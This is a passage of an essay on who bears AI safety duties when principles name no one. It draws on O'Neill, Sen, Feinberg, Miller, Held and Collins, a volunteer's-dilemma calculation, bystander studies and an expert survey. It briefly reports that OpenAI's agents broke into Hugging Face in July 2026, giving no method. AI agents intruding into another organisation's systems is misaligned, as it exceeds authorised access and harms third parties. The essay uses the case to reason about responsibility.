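SB 53 avoids most of this difficulty because it covers any developer that trains a large enough model, even if no one outside the company uses it. A large developer's framework must also cover internal use. California therefore has a clearer claim than the Commission to regulate what happens inside a laboratory, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The Commission can impose very large fines, but it may not be able to do so for the model that did most of the damage.

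## Who is obliged when the text does not say

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI told the company what had happened, although no AI law or principle clearly required it to. Most people would probably say OpenAI owed Hugging Face an explanation anyway. If they are right, a party can have a duty that no text assigns, and a principle such as "AI systems should be safe" might oblige someone without naming them.

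Philosophers have debated a similar question for decades, mainly about human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 states that everyone has a right to periodic holidays with pay, but it doesn't specify who owes a paid holiday to a self-employed farmer.

### A claim needs someone to meet it

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that a right of this kind is empty until an institution gives somebody the matching duty. Her main examples are rights to goods and services, such as food or medical care, but the argument works the same way for the untested hospital chatbot:

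1. A right is a claim on other people. If a patient has a right to something, somebody owes it to her.
2. Some claims hold against everyone. If she has a right that nobody tamper with the chatbot, every person in the world must leave it alone. She needs no institution to tell her who has wronged her, because it is whoever tampered.
3. A claim to a service can't hold against everyone in this way. If she has a right to a tested chatbot, somebody must do the testing, and eight billion people can't each do it.
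4. Until someone divides up the work, no particular person has wronged her by leaving the chatbot untested.
5. She therefore has no right to a tested chatbot until an institution, such as a legislature, assigns the testing.

O'Neill concludes that welfare rights "must be institutionalized: if they are not there is no right". Sen (2004) quotes this conclusion but disagrees with her.

Like Kant, O'Neill still accepts imperfect duties, which are real duties but leave people some choice about whom to help, when and how much. A developer could have an imperfect duty to make AI safer, and it would fail in that duty if it never did anything about safety. But the patient would have no valid complaint if the developer spent its safety budget on a different product.

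Two replies question how much this argument depends on the missing name. *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction*, an article on O'Neill's objection, argues that a person needs more than the duty-bearer's name to claim a right, so the objection applies best to abstract rights of every kind. In the White House pledges of 2023, for example, each company promised "generally" to empower its safety team, so customers knew whom to ask but not what they could ask for.

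Ashford, in *The Inadequacy of our Traditional Conception of the Duties Imposed by Human Rights*, doubts that duties to leave people alone are any easier to assign. Many serious harms now come from long causal chains involving huge numbers of people, few or none of whom can be singled out. The hospital with three connected AI systems is a small example. If an update to one system makes another miss a patient who is getting worse, nobody has tampered with anything, and no one can be identified as the person who harmed her. Institutions therefore have to divide up the duty not to harm her as well. Ashford concludes that both kinds of right are genuine before institutions divide up the duties, and that these rights are the reason to reform the institutions.

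### Rights in a manifesto

Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, had already partly allowed for rights without duty-bearers. He distinguished a claim *to* something from a claim *against* somebody. A child in a country with too few schools has a claim to an education because she needs one, "even if against no one in particular". Feinberg was willing to call this a right in a "manifesto sense". It is not yet a full right, which is a valid claim against someone, but he forgave manifesto writers for talking as though it were. He thought they were urging governments to treat the need as a guide to policy now and as a possible right later.

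This is probably the most charitable accurate reading of the Asilomar Principles and the superintelligence statement. It also gives the people who wrote them a next step, since the need remains unmet until somebody turns the claim into a duty.

Feinberg also imagines a place called Nowheresville, where people have duties but no rights. Its drivers must stop at red lights, but they owe this to the law and not to each other. If one driver runs a light and hits another, the injured driver has no grounds to complain of being wronged. Feinberg adds a ruler to whom people owe everything they promise one another, so only the ruler can object when someone breaks a promise.

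California's SB 53 slightly resembles Nowheresville, Joel Feinberg's imagined society in which people owe their duties to a sovereign rather than to one another. Developers owe their incident reports to the state, so if a report never arrives, only California can complain, not the organisation that the model attacked.

### Duties before anyone assigns them

Sen replies to O'Neill that "loosely specified obligations must not be confused with no obligations at all." In his view, if a freedom is important enough to count as a human right, anyone who can do something effective to protect it must give "reasonable consideration" to doing so. This is less than a duty to act, since nobody could act on every wrong. The person has to weigh the right against other demands on her, estimate how much difference she could make alone or with others, and consider what other people are likely to do. She may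 decide that she has more pressing obligations, but she can't dismiss the matter as none of her business.

Sen's example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which many neighbours were said to have watched without helping. He counts three wrongs: Genovese lost her freedom and her life, the killer broke a perfect duty not to attack her, and the onlookers broke an imperfect duty to consider what help they could reasonably give. Historians have since found that the story of the passive neighbours was badly exaggerated. Most saw or heard very little, and one shouted at the attacker. But Sen's analysis would still apply to anyone who watched and never considered helping.

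Sen's view would also apply to an engineer at a cloud company who notices that a hospital chatbot on its servers is giving wrong doses. No AI principle mentions her, and her employer neither built nor uses the chatbot. Under that view, she must still ask whom she could warn. In her case that is easy to answer, and the warning would take one phone call.

Sen's duty is much less useful against a company that has thought about the matter and decided to do nothing, because outsiders can't see whether the thinking was serious. The duty also lets a party take into account what others are likely to do, so all the parties in the original hospital story could have met it. The developer considered testing and reasonably expected the hospitals to do it, while the hospital manager reasonably expected that somebody already had.

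Henry Shue makes the duties more definite in *Basic Rights* (1980) by dividing them into three. He argues that every basic right comes with a duty to avoid depriving people of what the right protects, a duty to protect them from others who would, and a duty to help those who have lost it anyway. Different parties can hold each duty. For the hospital patient, the developer must not sell a chatbot that it knows to be dangerous, the government must see that careless developers get caught, and the hospital must treat her if she takes the wrong dose. James Nickel similarly argues that one right can place duties on several parties, with a person's own government usually first and others obliged to support it, press it to act or step in when it fails.

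Both philosophers include building institutions among these duties. Pogge (1995) assigns that task to more people than either of them does. On his account, calling something a human right means that every society should organise itself so that its members have secure access to it. Members who don't do what they reasonably can towards reform are helping to impose unjust institutions on the rest.

O'Neill could answer that this only moves the gap, because if nobody knows who must test the chatbot, nobody knows who must create the body that assigns the testing either. This answer is strong between countries. When the UN Secretary-General asks for a global framework on AI within a year, there is no world legislature to act on the request, and each government can wait for the others. The answer is weak within a country, because only a legislature can pass a statute. If a principle needs a statute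 to assign the work, the legislature has a duty that it can't easily hand to anyone else. The Council of Europe's AI convention uses this approach by leaving each state to decide who must test.

### Four reasons for choosing someone to put things right

Sometimes the harm has already happened, and the urgent question is who must repair it. The political philosopher David Miller calls this duty remedial responsibility, an obligation to put a bad situation right that falls more heavily on some parties than on others. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) he discusses four grounds for assigning it: a party may have caused the harm, be to blame for it, be able to put it right, or belong to the same community as the victims.

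These often coincide. OpenAI caused the break-in at Hugging Face, accepted much of the blame, and had the money and staff to help. They do not coincide in the following hypothetical case. A charity's free chatbot, which advises tenants on eviction notices, starts wrongly telling them that they can ignore a court date.

| Ground | Party | Connection to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Causing it | The start-up that built the model | Its model has a defect that no reasonable test would have found |
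| Being to blame | The charity's contractor | He saw the wrong answers in a trial and hid the results |
| Being able to help | The cloud company that hosts the chatbot | It can switch the chatbot off in a minute, and it employs plenty of lawyers |
| Sharing a community | The city's housing office | It serves the same tenants and owes them help as residents |

Choosing by blame seems fairest, but it is slow because somebody has to find the hidden trial results first. The contractor may also have no money. Choosing by ability is fast but hard on the cloud company, which did nothing wrong and would have to fix every customer's mistakes. It also rewards firms for staying ignorant, because a host that never learns how to inspect its customers' chatbots can say it was unable to help. Making the start-up pay because its model caused the harm would encourage other start-ups to be careful, but this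 start-up was already careful.

Miller doesn't rank the four grounds. He thinks people should weigh how strongly each party is connected to the victims, and that any one ground can be enough if it is the only one that applies. That is sensible, but four parties with competing interests are unlikely to weigh the grounds the same way. One partial solution is to decide who must act now separately from who must pay. The cloud company switches off the chatbot today, the housing office contacts the tenants this week, and a court decides later whether the contractor must reimburse the company and the office.

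The OECD's phrase "their roles, the context, and their ability to act" combines several of these grounds but gives no way to settle conflicts between them. Most AI safety principles concern what people should do before anyone has caused harm or earned blame. Drafters can then ask who is about to create the risk, usually the developer or the deployer, and who could reduce it most cheaply, but these can also be different organisations.

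### Whether an unorganised group can have a duty

Some texts address a group that has no way to make decisions together, such as "all AI labs". In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held argued that such a group can still be at fault. She imagined strangers in an underground carriage where one passenger attacks another. None of them could safely stop the attacker alone, but several could together. Held thought the group itself could be morally responsible for not acting if any reasonable person would see what it should do. If the right plan isn't obvious, the strangers could still be responsible for failing to organise themselves well enough to choose one.

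In 1998 Held wrote that the groups most likely to bear responsibility are organised ones, such as companies and states. When a random gathering is responsible, she thought, that responsibility is distributed among the people in it. Radenovic (2024) calls this wording careless, because the responsibility of people who calmly watch someone drown is not divided among them. If it were divided equally, each of a thousand onlookers would bear only a thousandth of the blame, and each member of a large enough crowd would bear almost none.

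Stephanie Collins disagrees with Held's earlier view. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), she argues that only a moral agent can have a duty to act, and that a group is an agent only if it has enough structure. She expands on this in *Group Duties*, a reply to critics of her 2019 book of the same name. Collins holds that a duty-bearer must be able to make decisions for moral reasons, which she thinks best explains why adults have duties while babies and dogs don't. A crowd on a beach can't make decisions either, although each person in it can.

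On Collins's account, a group can make decisions if its members are committed to a procedure for doing so, can each contribute to it, and act for the group when they carry out the result. The procedure can be as simple as three friends on horseback talking until they agree on a route. According to Gendreau's (2020) review of the book, Collins calls less organised groups "coalitions" if their members share a goal but have no procedure, and "combinations" if they have neither.

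OpenAI and Google have decision-making procedures, and an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum may have one, but AI labs as a whole do not. On Collins's view, then, the labs as a group did not breach a duty by failing to pause in 2023, because without such a procedure the group couldn't have a duty.

Individual labs still have duties. Collins argues that when only an organised group could do something important and no such group exists, individuals have "collectivisation duties" to take steps towards forming one. Once the group exists, it acquires the duty to act. Sometimes people don't need to form a group. If a rider falls from her horse, passers-by who all want to help can each do a sensible part without electing a leader.

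Larger problems such as climate change are harder because most people carry on with their comfortable lives. In such cases, Collins advises each person to do whatever is best assuming the others won't change. Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause was similar, since it expected careless rivals to keep going. But a lab that reasons this way would still have to take reasonable steps to organise the others, and critics could fairly ask what it had tried.

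Other philosophers think Collins is too strict. Olle Blomberg points out that each person on the beach can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" If they all reason this way, they could together have a duty to rescue the swimmer. Collins replies that she can also work out what her dog should do from the dog's point of view, but this doesn't give the dog a duty. Gunnar Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, disputes her defence of the claim that a group needs a procedure before it can have duties.

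The dispute affects whom a critic can blame more than what anyone should do. Held and Collins both think the strangers in the carriage should get organised, which requires somebody to speak first. Suppose one lab offers its rivals fair terms for a joint safety test and they all refuse. Held could say that the labs had failed as a group, while Collins would say that the lab that made the offer had probably done its duty and that the others may not have.

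### Why shared duties go undone

A job can go undone even when everyone agrees it needs doing and is willing to do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the simplest version of this problem in 1985 and named it the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose several firms build products on the same open model. A safety test of the model would be worth €100,000 to each firm, and any of them could run it for €25,000. One test is enough, because its results help every firm. The firms must decide whether to run the test at the same time and without talking to each other.

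A firm gets €75,000 if it runs the test, €100,000 if it doesn't but another firm does, and nothing if no firm does. Each firm would prefer that another firm run the test, but would rather run it itself than have no test.

If the firms are alike and none has a reason to go first, game theorists look for a probability of doing nothing that all of them could share. Call it *q*, and let *n* be the number of firms. The other *n* − 1 firms all do nothing with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. For a firm to be willing to leave its choice to chance, both options must be worth the same to it:

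> 75,000 = 100,000 × (1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹)

This gives *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.25, the cost of the test divided by its benefit to one firm. The probability that none of the *n* firms tests is therefore *q*ⁿ, or 0.25 × *q*.

| Firms | Chance that a given firm does nothing (*q*) | Chance that nobody tests (0.25 × *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 76% | 19% |
| 100 | 99% | 24.7% |

As the number of firms grows, *q* approaches 1 and the chance that nobody tests approaches 25 per cent. Adding firms makes the test less likely, even though each new firm could afford to run it. This happens because each firm lowers its own chance of testing until the chance that all the others fail to test is exactly 25 per cent, however many others there are.

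The firms could also settle on having one particular firm always test and the others never test. Nobody would gain by changing this, because the chosen firm would lose €75,000 if it stopped and the others already get the full benefit without paying for a test. But the firms need a way to agree on which one tests. A principle that named the firm would settle that, and among six firms it could cut the risk that nobody tests from 19 per cent to zero without the threat of a fine. The open wording that made agreement easier at Asilomar gives up this benefit.

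Naming a responsible party is not always enough. If the test cost €150,000, no firm would run it for its own benefit alone, even though the six firms together would gain €600,000. Drafters would then have to add a sanction or split the cost among the firms. A pause in AI development is harder still, because one volunteer can't provide it for everybody.

The calculation also assumes that firms care only about money and can't communicate. In laboratory versions of the game, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. The 25 per cent figure is therefore more useful for explaining the temptation than for forecasting what will happen.

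### Experiments on bystanders

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested the same temptation with a staged emergency in an experiment published in 1968, which they designed partly in response to the Genovese story. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life with other supposed students, whose voices were all recordings. One of them then seemed to have a severe seizure and asked for help. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to go for help.

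| People in the discussion, including the victim | Students who sought help before the seizure ended | Students who ever sought help | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 100% | 52 seconds |
| 3 | 62% | 85% | 93 seconds |
| 6 | 31% | 62% | 166 seconds |

Many of those who stayed in their rooms were worried. Their hands trembled, their palms sweated, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. They seem to have been stuck between wanting to help and thinking somebody else probably had.

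A real six-person discussion would have five bystanders besides the victim. If each had a 31 per cent chance of seeking help in time and they decided independently, the chance that none would is 0.69⁵, or about 16 per cent. The victim would then get help about 84 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 85 per cent with a single bystander, even though each of the five would be much less likely to act.

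Evidence from real incidents is more encouraging. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander helped in about nine out of ten, and help was more likely when more people were present.

Part of the difference may be that people in the street can see each other. A bystander who sees that nobody has moved knows that someone still needs to act, whereas Darley and Latané's students had no way to check. The hospital manager likewise couldn't see whether the developer had tested the chatbot, so the assumption that it had was hard to correct. Requiring developers to publish their test results, or to say that they had none, would help even if it didn't settle who should test, because a hospital that saw there were no results would know it couldn't rely on anyone else.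 This is an inference from fights to software, however, and a company that sees there are no results may still skip testing to save money.

### Whom the experts choose

People who work on AI risks largely agree on which parties should take the lead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, which placed the main responsibility on developers, regulators and standards bodies. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously several times and read each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

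The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI-enabled weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them assessed each one. They scored seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"): developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers such as cloud companies, governance actors (including governments, regulators and standards bodies), users, and affected people who may never use AI themselves.

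General-purpose developers received a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governance actors did on most. Affected people scored only 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts rated them and users the most vulnerable, usually at 4 or 5 on a separate scale. One expert wrote that affected people lack "both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

The scores are hard to interpret because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation to lead efforts against a risk, its capability to address the risk, and its causal influence on the harm. Philosophers treat these separately, and the last two resemble Miller's grounds of ability and causation. An expert could give a government 5 for cyberattacks because it ought to protect the public, even if it has no staff who can test a model. The same expert could give a developer 5 because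 only the developer can change the model, even if the expert thinks it will never do so unless a law requires it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they asked about responsibility as a whole and can't separate who could act from who should.

The experts agreed most about the actors with the highest scores and much less about those in the middle. Saeri and colleagues think more data wouldn't settle these disagreements, because they are mostly about values. For example, whether a cloud company should answer for what its customers' agents do depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes. The panel was also geographically unrepresentative, with 79 per cent from Europe and North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. But it's not obvious why worried people would assign more of the work to developers than to deployers.

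The experts often gave the top rating to two kinds of actor for the same risk, so a median of 5 doesn't make an actor solely responsible. Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility shared among many can become an "accountability sink", in which nobody holds it. The experts' comments suggest a way to divide the work. One pointed out that developers decide how a model is designed, and another that governments must "enact regulations and enforcement". A developer can therefore have the duty to test, and a government the duty to make sure the developer does, so that neither can fulfil its duty by waiting for the other to act.

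Even then, the government is a poor backup if it tends to fail when the developer does. Saeri and colleagues think this could happen, because competition discourages developers from taking precautions and also tempts them to press governments for weaker rules. In the volunteer's dilemma with two parties, each does nothing a quarter of the time. Because they decide independently, both fail only 6 per cent of the time. If whatever stopped one always stopped the other, both would fail 25 per cent of the time.
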